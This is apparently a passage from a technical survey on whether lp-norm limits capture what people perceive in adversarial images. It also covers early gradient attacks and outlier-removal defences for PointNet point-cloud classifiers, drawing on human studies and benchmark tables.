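Researchers originally limited the lp-norm of a perturbation so that people would not notice it, as *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) explains. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) divides this premise into two claims. The first is that a small norm is necessary for similarity, meaning that any two images that look alike differ by less than ε. The second is that a small norm is sufficient, meaning that any two images that differ by less than ε look alike.

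If images can look alike despite a large norm difference, an attacker can make inconspicuous changes that exceed the limit, and a network trained to resist changes within the limit may have no protection against them. If images with a small norm difference can look different, an attack can stay within the limit and still change what people see in the picture. Adversarial training might then teach a network to give that picture a label that people would reject.

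### Slightly rotated pictures

Earlier research had already shown that two images can look alike without a small norm difference. Sharif and colleagues measured the changes in two examples from that research, photographs of a dog and a horse, each 32 × 32 pixels. After a slight shift and rotation, a network classified the dog as a cat and the horse as a truck. The pictures still look much the same to a person, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each had changed. The l2 norm of each change was at least 15.8, and the largest change to a single value was at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual limit of 8/255 on that largest change would have to be about 28 times as large to include either picture.

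### A labelling test with 399 people

To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States through an online platform. Each person labelled 25 images, choosing from ten categories, and saw only one of three kinds:

- unaltered images from MNIST or CIFAR-10
- ordinary adversarial images, which fooled a network but were not meant to fool people
- misleading images, which were about as close to the originals by norm but were meant to fool both.

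The networks were the two that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD.

The l0 test used 75 digits. JSMA produced the ordinary adversarial images and changed 4.9% of the pixels on average. For the misleading images, a member of the team edited each digit by hand in a photo editor while checking the network's response. These edits changed 4.5% of the pixels, or about 35 per digit. The l2 and l∞ tests each used 100 CIFAR-10 photographs and gradient attacks, with norms of 6 and 0.1 respectively. In these two tests, the team steered the ordinary images towards a high SSIM with the original and the misleading ones towards a low SSIM.

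The table shows how often people chose the correct label.

| Norm | Unaltered | Ordinary adversarial | Misleading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| l0, about 4.5 to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l2 = 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l∞ = 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People who saw the misleading digits rated their confidence at 4.19 out of 5, close to the 4.47 of the most confident group, so they probably saw a clear but different digit. Confidence was about 3 for the misleading photographs, compared with 4.3 or more for the unaltered ones.

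At these budgets, a small norm difference therefore does not guarantee that people see two images as alike. Sharif and colleagues warn that this does not mean ordinary attacks usually fool people. An ordinary attack follows the network's gradient and does not search for the few changes that would also mislead a person. Even so, the ordinary l∞ images reduced people's accuracy from 91% to 79%, although the SSIM adjustment should have made them look better than plain PGD images.

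### Large budgets and small pictures

The norm limits for the photographs were large. A change with an l2 norm of 6, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by about 28 brightness steps. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average norm of 0.33 to make an ordinary CIFAR-10 network predict a randomly chosen target class. Sharif and colleagues chose 6 by trial because they found no published upper limit for invisible l2 changes.

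The l∞ budget of 0.1 allows each pixel value to change by about 25 brightness steps out of 255, roughly three times the usual limit of 8. Sharif and colleagues took this budget from Goodfellow and colleagues, whose rescaled pixel values had roughly twice the spread, so 0.1 probably meant a change about half as large in Goodfellow's images. Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to fool people with smaller budgets, but note that the attacks on the network might then fail too.

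The pictures were also thumbnails, although participants saw them at two and four times their original size as well. Changing a few dozen pixels is enough to redraw a digit of 28 × 28 pixels, so the results may not carry over to large photographs.

Sharif and colleagues used labels because "similar" can mean many things, and they doubted that asking people to rate similarity directly would be informative. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* had set the precedent in 2015, with 349 people judging whether altered MNIST images were digits and, if so, which ones. If two groups label an image and its altered version differently, the images must look different, but matching labels show only that the change didn't affect how people classify the image. The 89% accuracy therefore only weakly supports Sharif and colleagues' conclusion that 6 was a reasonable l2 limit.

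### High SSIM between different subjects

Sharif and colleagues also found that SSIM, which PASS uses to compare images after aligning them, has the same two faults. Two pictures of different animals had an SSIM of 0.89, and a picture made by swapping the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig scored 0.95 against its original. Noisy copies of the originals scored only 0.77 and 0.87, lower than the pictures that showed a different subject.

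The rotated horse scored only 0.36, although it looked almost the same as before. PASS's alignment stage should largely correct this error, but not the high scores for the wrong animal or face.

Combining measures does not necessarily solve the problem. If an image has to pass two tests and one of them rejects harmless rotations, those rotations are still rejected. If it has to pass only one, any image that either test wrongly accepts is accepted. Sharif and colleagues recommended that researchers keep running studies with people alongside any automatic measure.

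### Spotting a change of 8/255

Other researchers have tested whether people can spot the perturbation itself at the norm limits attacks normally use. Redgrave and Czajka (*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, 2025) showed 330 people 224 by 224 pixel photographs of birds. Each person saw ten birds in five versions, one unaltered and four with changes of up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 brightness steps out of 255, and judged whether each image had been altered. They almost always missed the 1-step changes, but identified most images with 4-step changes and over 80% of those with 8-step changes.

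Detection was easier than usual because the participants had seen an example of a strong perturbation, knew to look for one, and saw the same bird several times.

People noticed less in two other studies. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested perturbations meant to stop image generators from learning what a person looks like from photographs of their face. Volunteers correctly identified the perturbed image 60.8% of the time at 8/255 and 35% of the time at 4/255. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) introduced M-Attack-V2, an attack on models that process both pictures and text. Participants judged 50 images, half of them perturbed.

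| Study | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redgrave and Czajka, birds | more than half | over 80% | not tested |
| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack*, faces | 35% | 60.8% | not reported |
| *Pushing the Frontier*, M-Attack-V2 | not tested | 27.4% | 42% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the tasks and pictures differed. In the M-Attack-V2 study, people labelled fewer clean images correctly in the 8/255 test than in the 16/255 test, which suggests that they were partly guessing. *SCOOTER* asks people to rate how modified each image looks, instead of making them choose between "modified" and "unmodified".

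A second test of M-Attack-V2 compared four attacks with the same l∞ budget of 16/255. Ten people saw ten images from each attack and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two, so changes with the same l∞ budget can differ greatly in visibility. These percentages only compare the attacks with each other. They are not detection rates, because all 40 images were perturbed.

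Perturbations can also influence people without changing what they recognise. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit. One version might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants chose the one that looked more like a cat. With changes of two brightness steps, they chose the predicted version (in this example, the one perturbed towards "cat") 52% of the time, against 50% by chance, a small but statistically reliable difference across nearly 400 participants. A neural network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose the predicted version 85.3% of the time. When people had to name the object instead, they made few errors even at 16 brightness steps.

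### Perturbations made with robust networks

The network used to calculate a perturbation can matter more than the perturbation's norm. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs of animals using either an ordinary network or one trained to resist attacks, in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. Online participants saw each altered photograph for 0.2 seconds and chose from nine categories. The l2 norm of each perturbation was at most 30, equivalent to changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by about 20 brightness steps.

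Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers. When the perturbations came from a robust network and used the full budget of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. In a targeted version, people chose the attack's target category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changing the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

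Gaziv and colleagues had estimated that random changes with an l2 norm of 30 leave people's answers stable. So two perturbations can have the same l2 norm even though one looks like noise and the other makes a dog look like a different animal. A norm of 30 is about two and a half times the most that the usual l∞ limit of 8/255 allows on such an image, so this experiment does not show what happens within that limit.

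*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people recognise CIFAR-10 images perturbed by up to 8/255. The team's network, which led RobustBench with 73.71% robust accuracy, misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled these images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four were right, or if one person was right and highly confident, and 727 images failed this test. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, which suggests that the attack had made the image look like a recognisable object of the wrong class.

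The average person labelled about 64% of the 2,629 images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would label all the other images correctly and estimated an overall human accuracy of 90.46%. This is only a rough ceiling. All three people belonged to the research team, and they also mislabelled some of the unaltered versions, so the attack did not cause every error. But the attack targeted the network, and one that targeted people might fool them more often.

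*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar cases at 8/255, including a house that came to look like a road and a sea that came to look like mountains, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) reports that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably against robust networks. Better defences may therefore make it less accurate to assume that people see images with a small norm difference as alike, because fooling a robust network takes changes that are more meaningful to people.

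### Learned and fitted measures of visibility

A change to an edge can matter much more than the same change elsewhere, which lp-norms ignore, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out. Learned measures use a neural network to take such differences into account. The best known is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares two images by the values they produce inside an image-recognition network. Its distance is

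d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂,

where φ(x) lists the values from all the layers after scaling. At each position in a layer, LPIPS scales the list of feature values to length 1. If two features have values of 3 and 4, they become 0.6 and 0.8, and values of 6 and 8 become the same pair. Making both features stronger in proportion therefore does not affect the distance, but swapping the 3 and the 4 does. LPIPS also adjusts for the number of positions in each layer, so that large layers do not dominate.

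Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested the version of LPIPS described above, which has no extra weights fitted to human judgements. Online participants saw a photograph for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and a second image for one second, then judged whether the two images were the same. The pairs came from seven attacks at three strengths each, including attacks that shifted pixels or changed colours. LPIPS values from AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who answered "different", and LPIPS did better than the l2 norm even when the network was untrained.

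This correlation is between averages for each attack and strength, so LPIPS may be less accurate for individual images. It also does not provide a universal threshold at which changes become visible. *RAID* reports average LPIPS distances of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 for its changes of 8, 16 and 32 brightness steps, but these figures do not establish such a threshold.

Laidlaw and colleagues also used LPIPS as the limit for an attack, much as the Carlini-Wagner attack uses the l2 norm. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the attack reduced the accuracy of the most resistant network to 2.4%. At a given level of visibility, it was stronger than the lp attacks they tested.

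To fit a measure directly to people's ratings, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, collected 10,586 pairs of clean and adversarial images from 12 attacks. Fifteen of the 60 observers rated each pair. Those who noticed a difference within five seconds rated how annoying it was. The others looked at a map of the differences, amplified from 5 up to 20 times, until they could see something. This second stage distinguishes degrees of invisibility that ordinary rating scales group together.

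The Carlini-Wagner attack and FGSM with a budget of 0.005 produced most of the changes that people could hardly see. Among existing measures, PSNR, the rescaled squared error, matched people's ratings best overall, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.89. The l2 norm is therefore a fairly good guide when a collection ranges from invisible to obvious changes, but it is worse at comparing different kinds of change. For one photograph, PSNR was higher for an FGSM image than for a slightly warped image, although people rated the FGSM image at 0.33 and the warped image at 0.58, where 1 is the least visible change.

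Liu and colleagues' own model, A2SM, gives more weight to patches where the change is strong or the content is important. It reached a correlation of 0.984, but they fitted it to ratings from the same collection, so it may do less well on new kinds of attack.

### The norm as a minimum standard

Defenders of lp-norms can accept most of this evidence. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call the lp limit "highly limited" and say it does not perfectly match real threats. They defend it because it defines exactly which changes a network should withstand, so anyone can test a claim of robustness and refute it with a single successful attack. They also consider it almost certain that a network that fails this test will fail under more realistic conditions. *RobustBench* (2020) similarly calls robustness to small lp changes "necessary but not sufficient".

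On this view, the norm does not have to describe human vision. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) argues that no norm could, because the visibility of a change depends on the image it is added to, but still accepts lp robustness as a reasonable minimum. A minimum standard needs only to exclude changes that alter the correct answer. It can also leave out some changes that people overlook, so the rotated horse is not an objection to it.

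Images changed within a small norm limit look alike to people, but ordinary networks still misclassify them. In Redgrave and Czajka's tests, a normally trained ResNet-50 identified 73.7% of unaltered bird photographs but only 0.15% after changes of a single brightness step, which people almost never noticed. At a limit of 8/255, people can no longer recognise some of the altered images. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images, their network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, so it still misclassified about a fifth of the images that people could recognise. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, calls small perturbations a "toy" problem on which progress has nevertheless been slow.

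Carlini and colleagues' claim that a network that fails on lp changes will also fail on other changes is less secure. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one network against an attack that shifts pixels slightly. The network classified 65.3% of images correctly under that attack but only 2.6% under an l∞ attack. A network trained against l∞ changes classified 55.7% correctly under the l∞ attack but only 4.6% under the shifts. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, also found that training against strong elastic distortions could make a network more vulnerable to other changes. The claim holds if a realistic attacker can make small changes to any pixel as well as larger ones, but it may not hold if the attacker can only tilt a sign or put a sticker on it.

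### Attackers who do not need to hide

Real attackers rarely have to stay within such a limit. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that someone would want to attack and where the changed input had to be indistinguishable from the original, but found no compelling example. A less visible change can help an attacker deny involvement or avoid detection for longer, but if it fails, the attacker can usually make a larger change or start from a different input.

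Protective changes to photographs of faces come closer to a real case where the change must be invisible, because people want the pictures they post to look good. Even there, the picture normally only has to be non-suspicious, not indistinguishable from the original.

This objection defeats the claim that lp robustness proves security. It is weaker against the other uses that Carlini and colleagues give for adversarial tests, such as finding a network's worst-case errors or comparing its abilities with those of people. A network that changes its answer when a photograph changes by one brightness step has a fault, even if no attacker would exploit it.

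### How far the premise holds for images

In ordinary photographs, changes of one or two brightness steps per value (1/255 or 2/255) are usually invisible. At 4/255 to 8/255, whether people notice the change depends on the picture, the attack and how carefully they look. The object usually remains recognisable at 8/255, but the CIFAR-10 results show that this is not guaranteed for small images and robust networks. A change with a large norm can also be inconspicuous.

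At the smallest norm limits, people see the original and perturbed images as alike because no pixel changes enough for the arrangement of the changes to matter much. With a larger limit, one perturbation can add faint noise while another with the same norm can turn the pictured animal into a different one.

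## The first attacks on point clouds with image methods

FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack and PGD all follow a gradient with respect to the input, which is calculated the same way for coordinates as for brightness values. PointNet provides this gradient for all 3,072 coordinates of a ModelNet40 shape. In 2018, Xiang and colleagues applied the Carlini-Wagner objective to these coordinates. A few months later, Liu, Yu and Su applied FGSM and its iterated version in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (2019). *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025) credits the two teams with laying the foundation for attacks that move points. Both teams had to decide what counts as a small change to a shape.

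### Moving points under an l2 penalty

For an original cloud x and a changed cloud x′, Xiang and colleagues solved

minimise f(x′) + λ · D(x, x′).

Here D measures the size of the change, and f is Carlini and Wagner's margin loss with κ = 0. The constant λ multiplies the distance instead of the loss, so increasing it has the opposite effect to increasing their c. The attack fails if λ is too large, and the change becomes obvious if λ is too small. The attack searches for a good λ in ten rounds and keeps the smallest successful change. It needs no tanh substitution because point coordinates, unlike pixel values, have no fixed minimum or maximum.

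In the simplest version, each point xᵢ moves to xᵢ + δᵢ, and D is the l2 norm of all the shifts together.

Xiang and colleagues took 25 test shapes from each of the ten largest ModelNet40 classes, which include airplanes, bottles, chairs and toilets. They tried to make PointNet label each shape as each of the other nine classes. All 2,250 attacks succeeded. The l2 norm of the perturbations averaged 0.3032, with averages for individual class pairs ranging from 0.0874 to 0.4674.

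In a shape of 1,024 points that fits inside a ball of radius 1, a perturbation with a norm of 0.3032 could move every point by 0.0095 or a single point by almost a third of the radius. The actual changes lay between these extremes. About 80% of the points moved less than 0.005, and most of the others moved no more than 0.03.

Xiang and colleagues illustrated the attack with a bottle, because a change is easier to see on a simple shape, and judged the result "nearly indistinguishable" from the original. Indistinguishability is the strictest of the three senses of "imperceptible". They based this claim on their own pictures and did not ask other viewers, whereas the GeoA3 researchers later did ask them.

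The change was also far from the smallest possible. In *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran an untargeted version of the attack on PointNet and found an average l2 norm of 0.77. Their gradient attack, SubAttack, needed 0.16 and took about one second per shape instead of 94. An untargeted attack should need a smaller change than a targeted one, so the gap between 0.77 and the original targeted attack's 0.3032 probably reflects different settings. Chen and colleagues also scaled the shapes to fit a cube instead of a ball.

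### Chamfer and Hausdorff distance

The l2 norm cannot be used for added points, because they have no originals to pair with. Xiang and colleagues wrote that lp-norms do not fit data with an irregular structure and a varying number of points. They questioned whether the norm can be calculated, but not whether it matches what people see, and they used the l2 norm where points could be paired.

For added points, they used two measures that compare whole sets. Both start by finding, for each point y of the changed cloud S′, the nearest point x of the original cloud S, and squaring the distance between them. The Chamfer distance is the average of these squared distances, and the Hausdorff distance is the largest:

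Chamfer(S, S′) = average over all y in S′ of ( min over x in S of ‖x − y‖₂² )

Hausdorff(S, S′) = maximum over all y in S′ of ( min over x in S of ‖x − y‖₂² ).

Neither depends on the order of the points, and the two clouds can have different sizes.

Suppose an attack adds 100 points, and S′ contains only these. If each is 0.02 from the nearest original point, every squared distance is 0.0004, so the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances are both 0.0004. If 99 of the points instead lie exactly on original points and the last is 0.2 away, the Chamfer distance is 0.04 / 100, which is still 0.0004, but the Hausdorff distance is 0.04, a hundred times larger. The Chamfer distance can therefore be the same for a slight thickening of the surface and a single stray point.

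Both formulas measure distance only from the changed cloud to the original. This is enough when the attack leaves all the original points in place, but it would miss deleted points. A chair without its legs has a distance of zero to the complete chair, because every remaining point has an exact match. Xiang and colleagues did not allow deletions, so that the points would still cover the object.

Papers define the Hausdorff distance differently. The usual mathematical version covers both directions and is not squared, and some attack papers also omit the square. A squared distance of 0.01 corresponds to an ordinary distance of 0.1, so values from different papers are comparable only if the formulas match.

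Xiang and colleagues preferred to call it a "Chamfer measurement" rather than a distance because the formula breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour cannot be shorter than the direct route. For three clouds of one point each, at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. Their squared Hausdorff distance breaks the rule in the same example, although they still call it a distance.

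### Adding points

An attacker can put a new point anywhere in space, so there are far too many positions to search. Xiang and colleagues therefore started with copies of existing points and used optimisation to move the copies while keeping the originals fixed. They copied critical points, the ones that supply PointNet's maxima, because these lie where the network is most sensitive. At first the copies have no effect, since a duplicate cannot raise a maximum. The attacker can discard copies that hardly move, because they do not alter the shape.

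The attack reached every target with either measure, but the added points were in different places:

| | Hausdorff penalty | Chamfer penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 100% | 100% |
| Average number of points added | 88 | 51 |
| Average value of the penalty | 0.0105 | 0.00027 |
| Largest distance from the object | 0.18 | 0.42 |

The Hausdorff distance depends only on the farthest point. Once one point is 0.1 away, others can move just as far without increasing it, so the attack adds many points at moderate distances. The Chamfer distance averages over all points, so a few can move far if the rest stay close. This is similar to the difference between an l∞ and an l2 limit on an image.

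A distance of 0.42 is about a fifth of the diameter of the ball that holds the whole object. Xiang and colleagues noted that the Chamfer penalty produced more obvious outliers, points visibly off the surface formed by the others. They therefore included the Hausdorff penalty, despite its larger average values, and suggested combining the two.

They also tried adding one to three compact shapes, either rough balls or miniature airplanes, that a person could see but might not find suspicious. They started the shapes where many critical points from objects of the target class lay close together. The optimisation then adjusted each shape's position and form. For the balls, it penalised both their width and their distance from the object.

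| Added shapes | One | Two | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balls, 32 points each | 78.8% | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| Airplanes, 64 points each | 54.6% | 93.8% | 97.3% |

A single ball had to be large, averaging 0.54 wide, or more than a quarter of the diameter of the space around the object, while three balls averaged 0.18. The airplanes were meant to represent small drones hovering near the object. Xiang and colleagues did not test whether a person would accept a bottle with three tiny airplanes around it as ordinary.

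### Weak transfer to other networks

Many adversarial images also fool networks they were not made for, and Xiang and colleagues tested whether their point clouds did the same. They used a second PointNet trained from different starting weights, its successor PointNet++, which also processes groups of neighbouring points, and DGCNN, which links each point to its nearest neighbours. The clouds hardly ever produced the intended wrong class on these networks. The table shows how often they produced any wrong class.

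| Change | PointNet++ | DGCNN | Retrained PointNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moved points | 3.9% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| Added points, Hausdorff | 8.9% | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| Added points, Chamfer | 3.6% | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| Three balls | 8.9% | 16.9% | 48.3% |
| Three airplanes | 9.6% | 16.5% | 39.2% |

The loss Xiang and colleagues used may explain the poor transfer more simply than the special property of 3D networks they suspected. With κ = 0, the search stops when the target class barely leads on the attacked network, so a slightly different decision boundary is enough to undo the error. Carlini and Wagner needed a much higher κ to make nearly all their digits transfer. The 5.5% for the retrained PointNet fits this explanation, since that network had the same design as the attacked one.

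Despite the weak transfer, the other networks can still be vulnerable to direct attacks. When Chen and colleagues attacked DGCNN with the same method, they succeeded every time, although the average l2 norm rose to 1.39.

Other tests found more transfer. In *DUP-Net*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018) made their own adversarial examples with Xiang's methods. PointNet++ and DGCNN correctly classified about 90% of the clouds with moved points, but only 51% to 53% of those with added points. Liu and colleagues found that 30.6% of their successful one-step attacks on PointNet also fooled PointNet++, compared with 14.7% of the iterated ones. They attribute the difference to overfitting, since repeated steps adapt the change more closely to one network.

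### Three ways to limit a gradient step

For a point in space, FGSM's sign step leaves only eight directions if no gradient entry is zero, all of them along diagonals of the coordinate axes. The best direction for the attack may be straight up, but the sign step can't take it. Liu and colleagues therefore compared FGSM with two other steps. If g is the gradient for the whole cloud and gᵢ the part that belongs to point i, the three steps are:

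- a limit on each coordinate: δ = ε · sign(g)
- a limit on each point: δᵢ = ε · gᵢ / ‖gᵢ‖₂
- a limit on the whole cloud: δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂.

The per-point version moves every point the same distance, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The whole-cloud version is the l2 step from the section on FGSM, and it moves the points with the largest gradients farthest.

Suppose one of 1,024 points has a gradient 100 times as long as each of the others. The table shows how far the points move when each of the three steps has a total l2 norm of 1, the budget that Liu and colleagues used for the whole-cloud version.

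| What the limit applies to | Move of the sensitive point | Move of each other point | Directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each coordinate | 0.031 | 0.031 | eight |
| Each point | 0.031 | 0.031 | any |
| The whole cloud | 0.95 | 0.0095 | any |

Under the whole-cloud limit, the sensitive point moves almost the full radius of the ball. Liu and colleagues observed the same tendency in their experiments, where the whole-cloud step could create outliers while the per-point step did not. In preliminary tests, the iterated versions of all three succeeded about equally often, so the choice mainly affected how the result looked. However, Chen and colleagues argue that moving all points by the same amount also distorts the shape visibly, because it moves points that contribute little to the attack.

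On PointNet, many points do not move under any of these steps, because a point that supplies none of the maxima in the max-pooling layer has a gradient of zero.

### Clipping and projection onto the surface

Liu and colleagues tried two ways to make the whole-cloud attack less visible. The first, per-point clipping, limits how far any point can move from its original position to the average distance between a point and its nearest neighbour in the clean cloud. For 1,024 points scattered at random over a sphere of radius 1, that would be about 0.055. (Their printed formula gives every moved point exactly this distance, but they describe clipping as a way to limit large moves.) A clipped point can still leave the surface, but only by about the usual gap between neighbouring points.

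Projection is stricter and keeps every point on the surface. A CAD model's surface consists of flat triangles, and the attacker has to know which triangle each point came from. After a gradient step has moved a point to p′, the attack removes the part of the move that leads away from the triangle's plane:

p″ = p′ − n · ( n · (p′ − t) ),

where t is a corner of the triangle, n is the direction perpendicular to it, with length 1, and the product inside the brackets is a dot product. If the triangle lies flat at a height of zero and the step has moved the point to (0.3, 0.2, 0.1), projection returns it to (0.3, 0.2, 0). If the point is now outside the triangle, the attack moves it back to the edge. The object keeps its shape, and only the density of the points on its surface changes.

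The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks on ModelNet40, and the average l2 norm of the changes in a separate test on 16 of its classes. The iterated attacks used ten steps.

| Attack | PointNet | PointNet++ | l2 norm, PointNet, 16 classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole-cloud limit, one step | 58.8% | 36.5% | 1.0 |
| Whole-cloud limit, iterated | 90.1% | 96.4% | 0.6 |
| The same with per-point clipping | 77.0% | 91.2% | 0.4 |
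| The same with projection | 26.0% | 24.5% | 0.2 |
| Per-point limit, iterated | 88.1% | 96.6% | 0.7 |
| JSMA | 56.4% | 9.8% | 2.6 |

Clipping lowered the attack's success rate on PointNet by 13 percentage points, and projection lowered it by 64. Most of the attack's success therefore came from moving points off the surface. Liu and colleagues could barely see any change in the projected clouds, and a larger perturbation budget raised the success rate only to between 30% and 40%. Some of the drop from projection may come from confining each point to its own triangle, which can be very small, instead of letting it slide across the whole object.

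The norm is a poor indicator of outliers in these results. The per-point attack has a larger average norm than the iterated whole-cloud attack, but only the whole-cloud attack tends to create outliers. Liu and colleagues noted that the l2 norm does not account for the shape.

The follow-up paper *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) relaxed the projection, so that points could move across the whole surface and lie up to 0.05 away from it. This tolerance is only a fortieth of the diameter of the ball around the object, but it restored nearly all of the attack's effectiveness and made the change visible again. Success on PointNet rose to 89.8%, and the paper described the resulting clouds as noisy.

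### Outlier removal

Laser scanners make measurement errors that leave isolated points around the scanned object, and engineers already had a tool for removing them. The Point Cloud Library software package's tutorial *Removing outliers using a StatisticalOutlierRemoval filter* explains how to do this. In its example, a scan of a table, the filter removes about 31,000 of 460,400 points. Liu et al. and Zhou et al. used the same method as a defence, cleaning each cloud before the network classifies it.

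For every point xᵢ, outlier removal computes the average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

dᵢ = (1/k) · (‖xᵢ − xᵢ₁‖₂ + … + ‖xᵢ − xᵢₖ‖₂),

where xᵢ₁ to xᵢₖ are the neighbours. It then takes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of these values over the whole cloud, and deletes every point for which

dᵢ > μ + α · σ.

Suppose nine points each have an average neighbour distance of 0.05 and a tenth has 0.35. These distances have a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.09. With α = 1, the threshold is 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17, so the filter deletes only the tenth point. Liu and colleagues used ten neighbours and α = 1, while Zhou and colleagues used two neighbours and α = 1.1.

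Liu and colleagues tested the defence on ModelNet-Unique, the set of 16 classes mentioned above. They chose these classes by hand to avoid pairs in ModelNet40, such as chair and stool, that even people find hard to tell apart. Attacks succeed less often on the smaller set because it lacks these near-duplicates. The table gives PointNet's error rates on shapes it had classified correctly before the attack.

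| Attack | No defence | Outlier removal | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Whole-cloud limit, iterated | 74.2% | 16.2% | 37.1% |
| The same with per-point clipping | 45.2% | 10.9% | 32.6% |
| The same with projection | 4.3% | 2.5% | 6.8% |
| Per-point limit, iterated | 64.5% | 19.7% | 59.1% |
| JSMA | 40.9% | 0.5% | 9.0% |

Outlier removal reduced the iterated whole-cloud attack's error rate from 74.2% to 16.2%, but also reduced accuracy on clean shapes by 2.6%. It did better than adversarial training against every attack except the one-step version of the per-point attack, which the table leaves out. The adversarial training used one-step examples, so PGD training might have done better. Outlier removal weakened JSMA the most, as one would expect, because JSMA moves one point at a time by 0.5 along each axis, which leaves a few points far from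 everything else.

However, outlier removal also worked well against the per-point attack, which supposedly creates no outliers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to max pooling. The attack can't move points that have a zero gradient, so those points still describe the original shape. When the filter deletes some of the points that supplied the maxima, untouched points supply them instead. A successful defence therefore doesn't prove that a cloud had visible outliers, because deleting almost any of the influential points may help.

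When Zhou and colleagues attacked PointNet using Xiang's method of moving points, its accuracy was 0.7%. Deleting 500 points at random raised this to 64.7%, and outlier removal raised it to 81.4%, so much of the recovery didn't require locating the stray points. However, outlier removal deleted a larger share of the strongly moved points than random deletion did, and Zhou and colleagues' pictures show points far from the surface. Against added points, the two defences performed about equally well, with accuracies of 59% to 60%.

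### How far the defence holds

The fall from 74.2% to 16.2% depends on the budget and the dataset. In their follow-up, Liu and colleagues attacked PointNet on all 40 classes, with 100 steps and a budget of 2 instead of 1. The iterated whole-cloud attack then succeeded on 99.1% of shapes without a defence and on 56.9% after outlier removal. Deleting 200 random points only lowered the success rate to 98.4%, so against this stronger attack it clearly mattered which points the filter deleted.

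In most of these tests, the attacker also did not know about the filter. Zhou and colleagues consider it an advantage that outlier removal has no usable gradient, but this resembles gradient masking. Liu and colleagues made a simple change to the attack so that it ignored a random half of the points at each step and had to spread its changes more widely. This raised its success rate against PointNet with outlier removal from 56.9% to 70.1%, but weakened it against PointNet++ and DGCNN.

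Liu and colleagues concluded in their first paper that point cloud networks are easier to defend than image networks. Because an attack can move points any distance, they also recommended outlier removal as a basic check that any future attack should pass, and this recommendation has held up better than their conclusion. In *APC*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested PointNet on ModelNet40 with untargeted versions of the early attacks and with HiT, a newer attack that hides its changes in the more complicated parts of a shape. The table gives PointNet's accuracy.

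| Attack | No defence | Outlier removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Xiang and colleagues, moved points | 0.0% | 85.4% |
| Xiang and colleagues, added points | 0.0% | 80.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, iterated gradient | 12.5% | 84.6% |
| HiT | 0.9% | 16.7% |

Outlier removal also weakens the early attacks on real scans. The supplement to *APC* reports that on ScanObjectNN, a collection of scanned indoor objects, removing outliers raised PointNet's accuracy under the same three attacks from between 0% and 4.3% to about 76%.

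## Why norms and PASS miss what people see in a 3D shape

A ModelNet40 shape is usually represented by 1,024 points. If that many points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, whose area is 4π, or about 12.57, each point covers an area of about 0.0123 and lies about 0.11 from its neighbours. Whether a person notices that a point has moved depends partly on how far it moves relative to this gap, which no lp-norm takes into account.

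### Points that trade places

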